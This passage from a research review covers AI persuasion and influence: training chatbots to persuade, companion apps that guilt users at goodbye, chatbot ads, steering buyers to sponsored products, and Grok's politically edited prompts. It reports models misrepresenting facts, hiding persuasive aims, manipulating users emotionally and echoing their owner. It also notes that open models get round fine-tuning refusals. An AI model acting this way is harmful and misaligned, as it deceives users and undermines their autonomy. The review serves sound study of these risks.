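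A pattern of small rises remains. Misbehaviour went up in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, although the models had been instructed to do the opposite. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, and the trained models again won more often. Populist language rose by 14% to 25% in all four trained models. Misrepresentation also rose in all four, though Qwen's rise was smaller than the judge's run-to-run variation. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation shrank to 77.4% with text feedback and became a small fall with rejection fine-tuning. The evidence for a change in style is therefore stronger than the evidence for an increase in false numbers.

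El and Zou checked the automated judge against human labels on 20 examples of each behaviour, and the two mostly agreed. But 20 examples are too few to rule out an error rate of a few percent, and Qwen's social media disinformation rose by only three percentage points. Such errors would create a false rise only if they were more common in the model's posts after training.

A simulated reader sees only two posts and can't look anything up. Real people sometimes recognize made-up facts, and El and Zou acknowledge that people might penalize posts containing them. GPT-4o-mini might also favor phrasing that people don't care about. One test with real people suggests that these differences don't fully explain the trained model's success, at least for sales. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products, one from untrained Llama and one from Llama trained with text feedback, and asked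 which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% in simulation. The significance test treats the 925 answers as independent although they came from 38 people, so it somewhat overstates the certainty.

That test is good evidence that a model can learn from a simulated audience how to please a real one, but it doesn't show that lying was the reason. In simulation, the same Llama model's win rate rose by about six percentage points after training, while misrepresentation rose by only a third of a point, so nearly all of its extra sales must have come from pitches that GPT-4o did not flag. El and Zou ran no such test for votes or likes, so the paper's political findings rely entirely on simulated voters.

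The study also does not show that any campaign or company trains models this way. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks. Anyone with an open model can avoid that restriction, and El and Zou's full set of experiments took only about 75 hours of computing on a single high-end chip.

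### Companion apps that won't say goodbye

An obvious measure of success for a companion chatbot is how long people keep talking to it. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023), published by the company Chai, is an early account of training for this. Chai trained a reward model on signs of engagement in users' behaviour, then had its chatbot draft several replies at each turn and send the one with the highest score. In A/B tests on new users, this lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. The underlying model, GPT-J, was weak by today's standards, so there was probably more room for improvement than there would be now. Chai's work matters mainly as a precedent for Meta's chatbots, which learned from similar predictions of how users would respond.

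A chatbot's response to a goodbye is more telling than the length of a conversation. A user may talk for a long time because they enjoy it, but one who says goodbye has stated a wish to leave, which conflicts with the company's interest in keeping them. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers held short conversations with chatbots on six platforms. After four exchanges they sent an ordinary farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the answer. They collected 200 answers per platform and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. Some chatbots made the user feel they were leaving too soon, or implied that the chatbot would be hurt if the user left. Others pressed the user with questions, or wrote as though the user couldn't leave without the chatbot's permission.

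*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study, describes what this is like over a longer time. Participants said that their companions ended every turn with a follow-up question. One man told his companion he felt a bit down and, after some comforting words, said he felt better. The conversation could have stopped there, but the companion asked him to describe the feeling further and added "I've got all the time for you." When another participant left for school, his companion would ask to hear all about it that night.

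These deployed products do behave this way, but their makers may not have trained them to. A chatbot that has learned to play a devoted partner from romantic fiction and role-play might well sulk at a goodbye, since characters in such stories do. Chai and Meta have documented rewards for keeping people talking, but for other apps the goodbyes are only indirect evidence of such training. A company can't easily claim it didn't know about the problem, because sending the chatbot a farewell message would reveal it within a few minutes.

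People also have reasons to stay that don't involve tricks. The interviewee who felt down said his companion's words had helped, and a friend would also ask about someone's day. The case for manipulation is strongest when the message uses guilt or falsely suggests that the person can't leave.

### Adverts inside chatbots

Until recently, most general-purpose chatbots earned money from subscriptions, if at all. Google put adverts into its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025. OpenAI began showing adverts to ChatGPT users on the free plan and the cheap Go plan in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published on 21 October 2026, ChatGPT's adverts now run in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers have bought them. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number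 of advertisers at 20,000 in late August. By the end of August, the adverts were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Anthropic, by contrast, has promised to keep Claude free of adverts and of advertisers' influence.

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes how OpenAI sold adverts as of May. Advertisers paid per view or per click, and an auction weighted each bid by the advert's relevance to the conversation. Such auctions usually multiply the bid by a relevance score, so a $2 bid with a relevance of 0.9 scores 1.8 and beats a $3 bid with a relevance of 0.5, which scores 1.5. The winner then pays just enough to stay ahead, here about $1.67. An advertiser whose product is less relevant to the conversation therefore has to bid more to win.

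OpenAI says the adverts in ChatGPT, which are labelled and appear below the answer, don't influence what the answer says. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a design that fits this claim. A separate language model reads the conversation and picks candidate adverts, which then compete in an auction, as Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) also reports. If the advertising system fails, the user still gets the answer.

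This account comes from OpenAI, but there is no documented case of an advertiser buying a change in an answer. Adverts could still influence the model indirectly, even if they are kept separate from its answers. A company that earns from adverts makes more money when people see more of them, so it has a new reason to prefer the version of its model that people talk to longer. This is an inference from incentives, and OpenAI has committed to putting the user's benefit ahead of revenue.

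OpenAI keeps changing its rules for adverts in ChatGPT. In February it said that it matched adverts to the current topic, past chats and past reactions to adverts. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that by August it was using the current conversation but not past chats or memories, which is more private. But OpenAI also allowed some health and finance adverts, after changing its rules four times since March, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). In October it introduced larger visual adverts and more tools for measuring their effect (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, OpenAI, 2026). *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) had pointed out at the launch that OpenAI reserved the right to add new "formats, objectives and buying models", and Battelle expected it to follow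 the path of Google and Facebook.

### What happens when the chatbot itself sells

An experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, shows why it matters to keep adverts out of the answer. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books on display as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

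| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

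Random choice would give 20%. The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

Telling the chatbot to persuade had a very large effect, similar across all five models, while switching from a search page to a chatbot without that instruction had no significant effect. Labels and a warning made little difference, and the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be chance. When the chatbot had to hide its aim, it persuaded fewer people, but few of them noticed. The models promoted the sponsored books mostly by making the others less appealing, either adding caveats or describing them in a flat sentence or two. Conversations with more of this ended more often in a sponsored choice. The models rarely made up facts.

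Most participants didn't care much about their choice, however. Salvi and colleagues offered each person a dollar in place of the book, and more than 60% of every group took the dollar, although the average book cost $7.40. People who had used a persuasive chatbot kept their book as often as the others, which the researchers see as a sign of real conviction. It could equally mean that they liked one decent novel as much as another. People with a firm preference, or people spending their own money on a laptop, might be harder to persuade. Some participants did mind the promotion. After participants learned which books the experimenters had promoted, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups and one point in the search group.

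ChatGPT's adverts, as OpenAI describes them, are closer to the conditions in which the chatbot only placed the books. The larger effects came from instructions that the researchers wrote, but a shop or any other operator could put similar instructions in a system prompt today. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models that an operator had steered towards sponsored products, and found that users could defeat the sponsored recommendations with a short request for a table. A table gives every product the same columns, which makes it harder to describe one warmly and skip over the rest. But users have to think of asking for one, and in Salvi and colleagues' experiment fewer than a quarter of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot without labels noticed any bias.

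## Training a model to change minds

A click or a purchase shows what someone did after reading a text, but not whether the text changed their mind. To train a model for persuasion, a developer has to ask people for their opinions before and after a conversation with it and train on the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, the largest on AI persuasion up to then. They published the experiments in *Science* in December 2025.

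The researchers recruited 42,357 adults in the UK through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Some joined more than one experiment, so there were 76,977 responses. Each person got one of 707 political statements, for example that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They answered three questions about it on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. They then chatted with one of 19 models for two to ten turns and answered the same questions again. The average conversation took seven turns and nine minutes. A control group chatted about cats, iPhones or working from home.

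The researchers told each model to persuade the person to agree with the statement, or to agree more strongly if they already did, without revealing this aim. Participants learned of the aim only at the end. The experiments therefore measured how well models persuade when told to, which may differ a lot from how much an ordinary chatbot sways its users.

### Imitation and selection

The team tried two training methods. One was imitation, in which a model learns to reproduce conversations that worked. To find them, the researchers dropped the conversations with weak models, then predicted each remaining participant's final opinion from their starting opinion, the issue, their politics, their age and other details. They kept the quarter of conversations in which people finished furthest above the prediction. If the prediction was 55 and someone finished at 75, that conversation counted as a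 success. About 9,000 of these conversations became training examples. Many probably succeeded by luck, because some people would have given a higher rating the second time whatever the chatbot wrote.

The other method used a reward model to choose replies. To build it, the researchers cut each of 56,283 conversations from the first experiment into pieces ending at successive turns. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict, from the conversation so far, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. They also trained it to predict what the user would write next, whether they would give the last message a thumbs-up and how they would rate the conversation. These extra tasks helped stop it memorising quirks of the training data.

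Suppose someone who rated the net zero statement at 40 writes that they can't afford a higher heating bill. The chatbot's model drafts 12 replies. One is about the falling price of wind power, another is a question about what the person pays now, and another is about how insulation would cut the bill. For each draft, the reward model takes the conversation with that draft added and predicts how much the person's opinion will have changed by the end, say 5 points for wind power, 3 for the question, 8 for insulation, and less than 8 for each of the other nine. The system sends the reply about insulation. When the person answers, the model writes 12 new drafts and the process repeats. The third experiment used 20 drafts per turn.

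The chatbot's own model learns nothing from this selection. How much it helps depends roughly on three quantities:

gain per reply ≈ ρ × σ × m

Here σ is how much the drafts differ in persuasiveness, ρ is the correlation between the reward model's predictions and the drafts' real effects, and m is how many standard deviations the best draft in a batch is above the average. On a bell curve, m is about 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20, so writing 20 drafts instead of 12 adds only about 15% to the gain. If the drafts are all alike, σ is close to zero and the model gains almost nothing. In these experiments, all the drafts in a conversation followed the same persuasion strategy, which kept σ small. The researchers expect choosing among drafts with different strategies to work better.

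### What the training achieved

On two open Llama models, selection by the reward model added 2.32 percentage points to a persuasive effect of about 7.3. Imitation added 0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero, and using both was no better than the reward model alone. On commercial models, which the team couldn't train by imitation, the reward model added about 0.6 points on average. These are the persuasive effects for each model, in percentage points:

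| Model | Without persuasion training | With the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.93 | 8.97 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 7.64 | 9.76 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.38 | 8.09 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.62 | 8.89 |
| Grok-3 | 9.05 | 9.66 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.51 | 11.78 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.76 | 12.74 |

The figures for GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 come from the third experiment. In the second, the reward model made no difference to GPT-4.5 or the older GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that commercial models' drafts may resemble each other more, which would leave the reward model less variety to choose from.

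The paper's headline figure, that post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, matches the result for the smaller Llama. That model can run on a laptop, and selecting among its candidate replies made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. But a fine-tuned GPT-4o, trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants, chose every reply the small Llama sent. Anyone copying the method would need a similar model to choose replies. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which rejected El and Zou's election task as unsafe, accepted this job, although here GPT-4o was being trained to predict how persuasive replies would be, not to write them.

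### Size, personal details and facts

Larger models persuaded more when they had the same post-training. The smallest, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, moved opinion by 1.2 points, and the largest Llama model moved it by 8.7. But among models post-trained by their developers, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with only 0.3 points more persuasion, with a plausible range of −1.2 to 1.9.

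Personalising messages to the user made them only slightly more persuasive. The team put people's starting opinions and reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations that included such details, and gave the reward model each person's age, politics and other characteristics. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. These effects are small for a technique that has caused public alarm since Cambridge Analytica's claims about "microtargeting" voters in 2016.

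The instructions given to the models mattered more. Each model got one of eight prompts, most of them based on research into how people persuade each other. The most effective prompt told the model to lead with evidence the user was unlikely to know, cite specific studies and avoid emotional appeals. As mentioned earlier, this information prompt had an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a basic prompt that only asked the model to persuade. Two well-known techniques did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views. They might still work well for human canvassers, who may come across as more sincere when they listen.

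Differences in the number of factual claims seem to explain much of the pattern. The researchers used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and its counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions, and 75% among the commercial models. The researchers assigned the prompts at random but not the number of claims, so something else that accompanied the claims, such as longer or more confident answers, could have caused part of the effect.

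Results from newer models cast some doubt on this explanation. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and two American issues, a $15 minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. Their first experiment used Hackenburg's information prompt word for word. With all models taken together, the information prompt did no better than a plain instruction to persuade in either experiment. In the second experiment, GPT-5 raised the share of people who took its side by 20.4 percentage points with the plain instruction, but by only 11.0 with the information prompt. The information prompt increased Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7, but in the first experiment it added less than one point for each.

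The information prompt did make the models cite more sources and numbers, but in Chen and colleagues' analysis of 4,790 conversations, people's opinions didn't change more when the chatbot cited more of them. Opinion change correlated most strongly with suggestions to act, such as calling a state representative, which GPT-5 made unusually often under the plain prompt. Persuasion could be causing the suggestions, since a chatbot may suggest a phone call only once the user seems to agree. The choice of issues may also matter. Americans have argued about the minimum wage for years, so a chatbot probably has fewer new facts to offer them than on many of the 707 British statements.

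### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the models' factual claims were true. A version of GPT-4o that could search the web scored all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100 for accuracy, and 81% scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for calling a claim accurate. Its scores agreed well with those of human fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 GPT-4o, so it is less certain how well the checker scored the other models' claims.

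The most persuasive combinations tended to be the least accurate. With the information prompt, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, 62% of them accurate. With other prompts it made fewer than ten, 78% of them accurate. At those rates, 25 claims would include roughly 16 accurate ones and nine inaccurate ones, while ten would include eight and two, so the user hears more of both with the information prompt. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell with that prompt, from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third.

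Training had smaller effects. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Imitation raised it by 4.9 points but did not make the models significantly more persuasive.

These results don't show that falsehoods persuade better than facts. After the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. Telling the large Llama to make up information didn't make it more persuasive either, though this was a mild test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which led the study with several universities, offers a possible explanation for the inaccurate claims in *How do AI models persuade?*. A model that has to keep producing facts may eventually run out of reliable ones and fall back on weaker material.

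The team estimated how persuasive all these techniques could be together by using a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations whose combination of model, prompt, training and personalisation looked most persuasive. People's views moved by 15.9 points on average in these conversations, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Those who had initially disagreed with the statement moved by 26.1 points. The chatbots made 22.5 claims per conversation, about four times the usual number, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% normally.

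### Conversation against a written message

Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message from a model instead of having a conversation with it. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation moved it by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and a conversation by 3.6 more. The advantage of conversation also matters for the training methods, because a system that picks the best of 12 replies at every turn can do so several times in a conversation but only once with a single message.

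The researchers went back to participants in the first experiment after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. The effect of the written message faded less, from 6.05 to 3.00 points, while the effect of conversation fell from 8.80 to 3.17 in the same comparison, leaving conversation with almost no advantage. The one-month estimate for the message is imprecise, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 4.5 points, so conversation could still have a modest lasting advantage. Even so, the large immediate effects that a reward model learns to predict may be a poor guide to which conversations have lasting effects.

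### Why two versions of GPT-4o differed

GPT-4o became more persuasive without any persuasion training by the researchers. The August 2024 version shifted opinions by 8.62 points and the March 2025 version by 11.76. (The gap of 3.5 points mentioned earlier also includes conversations in which the reward model chose the replies.) The team estimates that training a model with a hundred times more computing power would add 3.2 points, about as much as OpenAI's ordinary product updates added in seven months. The proportion of accurate claims fell by 12.5 percentage points between the same two versions.

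OpenAI's announcements gave no sign that it was training the model to change minds. According to *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025), a summary on the company's user forum, the March update followed instructions more accurately, handled coding tasks more smoothly and wrote more clearly and concisely. The announcement that Willison (2025) quotes also promises fewer emojis and better handling of detailed instructions, especially prompts containing several requests.

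Better instruction-following could explain much of the gap. The information prompt is a long list of requests: find new evidence, cite studies, use analogies, anticipate misconceptions. A model that follows such lists more faithfully will produce more facts when someone asks for them. The newer version's lead over the older one was larger with the information prompt than with the others, which fits this explanation. The same improvement would help a model write code or plan a holiday, so OpenAI had reasons to want it other than persuasion.

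OpenAI's training on user approval is another possible cause, if people prefer confident answers and those answers are more persuasive. Neither explanation rules out a deliberate effort, since training a model to persuade could produce the same scores. The result shows that a company can make its chatbot considerably more persuasive without announcing it, and perhaps without noticing.

### Why imitation worked in another study

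In October 2026, Dalmiere and colleagues found almost the opposite about training methods. Imitation helped, but further training on pairs of arguments hardly did. They used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama as Hackenburg's team, in a version modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to make texts more persuasive until they trained it on conspiracy websites. They then trained it to imitate arguments from a persuasion dataset published by Anthropic, and finally on pairs of arguments from the same dataset. They randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts on ten issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico or the future of the penny. Some texts were neutral, and the others came from GPT-4 or one of the three trained models.

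Putting the results in the same unit removes part of the disagreement. Based on the standard errors Hackenburg's team report, 2.32 points is about 0.15 standard deviations, after adjusting for people's starting opinions. Dalmiere's study had about 175 people per group, and its result for training on pairs is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.18 standard deviations to a gain of about 0.24, so it was too small to detect a benefit the size of the reward model's.

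The methods also differ. Dalmiere's team changed the model's weights using pairs of arguments from a dataset the model had already been trained to imitate, so, as the team notes, it may have had little left to learn. Hackenburg's reward model was trained on new evidence about which conversations had worked, and it was applied at every turn to the reply the person was about to read.

The results on imitation do differ, since Hackenburg's gain of 0.26 points is only about 0.02 standard deviations, compared with 0.30 in Dalmiere's study. The most likely reason is that the models started with different abilities. Hackenburg's models could already hold a conversation and had a prompt telling them how to persuade, so copying good conversations taught them little. Dalmiere's model had just learned to write like a conspiracy website. Showing it clear arguments about a stated claim may have taught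 it the basics of writing an argument, which any competent model already knows. Dalmiere's team also describe no step that kept only the arguments that had persuaded people, so the gain need not come from copying successful persuasion.

Measuring the change in standard deviations also exaggerates the contrast. Dalmiere's team averaged each person's change over ten issues before calculating the standard deviation. Averaging reduces random variation, so the standard deviation is smaller and the same shift in opinion looks larger.

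More puzzlingly, GPT-4 did no better than the neutral text, even with a persuasive prompt and each reader's personal details. In Hackenburg's experiments, by contrast, a single message from GPT-4o moved opinion by six points. Until someone explains why GPT-4 failed here, it seems unwise to rely on this study for the size of the gain from imitation, particularly as the team hadn't registered their analysis in advance.

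### Whether companies train chatbots this way

Neither these studies nor OpenAI's documents describe a company that trains a public chatbot to change opinions. AISI wrote in December 2025 that there was little evidence of anyone using such systems for malicious persuasion at scale. But most companies keep their training methods private, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it may seem.

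In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, its main system for tracking and managing severe risks from new models. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that the company seemed to be treating persuasion less as a core risk and more as a question for society, regulators or its usage rules. Limits on campaigning apply to what customers do with a model, so they wouldn't catch an update that makes ChatGPT itself more persuasive. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does cover the company's own models, but says that they don't yet fully follow it.

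Persuasion tuning also faces a practical obstacle, because a change of opinion leaves no record unless someone asks the same question twice. Hackenburg's team had to pay tens of thousands of people to answer. A company with millions of political conversations could try replacing surveys with a model that estimates each user's opinion from their messages at the start and end of a chat. The estimates would be rough, but Meta's advert writer also learned from rough predictions.

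## Political positions set by developers, owners and governments

Steering a model's opinions takes far less work than training it to persuade, since editing the system prompt can be enough. Outsiders know more about this practice at xAI than at other developers, because xAI's edits have repeatedly gone wrong in public.

### Grok's changing instructions

For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X, kept answering unrelated questions with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that the baseball question mentioned earlier came from a podcast that wanted a player's statistics. When a user asked about these claims, Grok replied that it was "instructed by my creators at xAI" to address the topic, according to SpaceDaily. Musk himself had accused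 South African leaders of promoting such a genocide.

A chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but xAI confirmed the main point. It said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, IT-Online reported. It also promised to tighten its reviews and monitor Grok around the clock. It didn't say what happened to the staff responsible, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

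The changes in July were company policy. In June, Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it said that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier, and he promised a fix. By 6 July, Grok's prompt included instructions to give "politically incorrect" answers and to assume that viewpoints in the media were biased. Fortune (2025) reported an answer in which Grok called the election of more Democrats "detrimental". Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction, then restored it on 15 July.

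The New York Times tested the effect by asking Grok 41 political questions under prompts that xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes one question, which asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to choose under the May prompt but named the left under the July prompt. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. A business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, which is good evidence that the prompts caused the slant. Later edits brought Grok closer to neutral again, according to Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre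 of AI bias debate*.

Musk has kept advertising Grok's politics. Fox News reported that he promoted a later version, Grok 4.20, as the least "politically correct" chatbot. Alaska News' *AI chatbots are weighing in on Senate races from Alaska to Maine* (2026) tracked four chatbots' answers on six US Senate races for two months before the November election and found that Grok leaned Republican. But Grok doesn't simply repeat its owner's views. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the chatbot criticised Musk that same month for the company he kept on X.

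### Prompts, training and sources

System prompts are easy to change but imprecise, since an instruction to be "politically incorrect" doesn't specify which positions to take. Grok's answers moved towards Musk's views on the economy but away from them on social issues.

Post-training has a deeper effect than a system prompt because it changes the model itself. *Open-sourcing R1 1776* (2025) describes how the search company Perplexity retrained R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to answer questions that the original avoided or answered with the Chinese government's line. Experts identified about 300 censored topics, which Perplexity used to build a training set of about 40,000 prompts. Perplexity presented this as removing a bias, but the same procedure could add one, and a user couldn't find it by reading the system prompt.

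A model's position can also come from the text it learns from or looks up. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) describes how the programmer Simon Willison found in July 2025 that Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI explained that when users asked what Grok thought, the model inferred that it should align with its company or its owner. If this account is right, nobody had ordered the searches. xAI then told Grok to answer from "independent analysis" instead.

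Governments can influence the text a model is trained on without access to the model. *Propaganda is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found material from China's state-coordinated media in a large public training dataset. Further training on such material made an open model's answers about China's leaders and institutions more favourable. Commercial chatbots also answered questions about them more favourably in Chinese than in English, although that difference could partly reflect limits on what else people can publish in Chinese.

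Estimates conflict on how often chatbots repeat propaganda from search results. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by a pro-Russian network called Pravda in 33% of its tests. NewsGuard built its test around those claims, so its figure is a poor guide to how chatbots answer ordinary questions. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found disinformation in only 5% of answers and references to Pravda sites in 8%. They suspect that chatbots cite such sites mainly when reliable sources have published little on the question.

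### Rules in the United States and China

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", a phrase that Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* quotes. The order doesn't cover the models that companies sell to the public, though a company may not want to maintain a separate model for the government. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance that told agencies to write the requirements into their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

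The order is narrower than its title suggests. It forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can show compliance by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. So a slant that is unintended or that the vendor discloses doesn't clearly break the rule. The order isn't politically neutral itself, because its example of a dogma to keep out is diversity, equity and inclusion.

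China regulates generative AI services offered to the public. Its interim measures, in force since August 2023, require output to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. A 2024 technical standard turned these requirements into tests. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a second set, which includes questions about China's political system and history. A company therefore can't comply by refusing everything political, and has to train its model to give acceptable answers. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. Some companies also filter answers as they appear. RUSI's *It's the Algorithm, Stupid* describes DeepSeek as censoring itself in real time.

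### How companies and outsiders measure slant

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with pairs of requests, such as for an essay defending a Democratic policy and another defending the Republican alternative. An automated grader checks whether the model engages equally with both requests, whether it acknowledges objections and whether it refuses either request. On 1,350 pairs, Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed 95% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

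OpenAI tests its models for political bias by asking about the same topic with different slants. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from charged liberal to charged conservative. A grader looks for faults such as giving a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side or escalating the user's language. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any political bias. That percentage is based on all answers, including recipes and code, so it is a poor measure of bias in political conversations.

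Outside tests have mostly found that AI models lean left. In one study, more than 10,000 Americans judged 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. *AI's Political Architecture*, an article by one of the researchers in Free Systems, reports that participants rated Grok the most left-wing. These ratings reflect perceptions, and an accurate answer can look slanted if the facts favor one side. The Washington Post also found that every chatbot it tested, including Grok, leaned left.

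In October 2026 the research group Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in 479 American elections, three times each, and told them not to hedge. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers that named a major-party candidate, and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92%, according to 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*. Because both models often refused, these shares fall to 75% and 66% when all answers are counted. When Convovo switched off web search and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the elections and GPT in 43. The ChatGPT and Grok apps also refused to answer the original question. The models showed these preferences when Convovo used developer access, left web search on and demanded a name, and most voters never use a chatbot that way. Still, chatbots recommended candidates to some voters before the midterms, according to McQue (2026),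 in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

Grok has tested as the most left-wing model, as favouring Republicans and, by one measure, as the most neutral. Vetto, an evaluation company, had a simulated user push models to abandon neutrality over 26 to 30 messages. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 57% and GPT-5.5 34%. The tests used different versions of Grok and measured different things. A model can stay neutral under pressure from a user and still pick Republicans when required to give a name.

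### Advising or Convincing?

When companies test a model by asking for an essay on each side of an issue, they can miss a political lean. The model may argue both sides equally well on request and still favor one when someone asks for help deciding. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) set out to expose this weakness in the tests.

The researchers put 220 contested questions to six models, 50 of them about public policy and the rest about moral dilemmas, etiquette, software choices and trust in AI. They first made each model choose a side six times per question and treated its usual choice as its position. In fresh conversations, they then asked the model to argue for a given side, or told it which way the user was leaning and asked for help thinking the question through. In another version, the user had to make the decision personally. Two other models scored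 each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that supported the tested model's position.

Suppose a reply scores +3 when the user already agrees with the model and +1 when the user disagrees. Two quantities summarise the pair:

own influence = (3 + 1) / 2 = 2

user's influence = (3 − 1) / 2 = 1

If a model always sides with the user, it scores +4 and −4, so its own influence is 0 and the user's is 4. If it always pushes its own view, it scores +4 both times, so its own influence is 4 and the user's is 0.

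Asked to argue a side, all six models did so almost perfectly, with an average user's influence of 3.87 and hardly a trace of their own position. They differed when a user wanted help thinking through a policy question:

| Model | Own influence | User's influence | Replies without a verdict |
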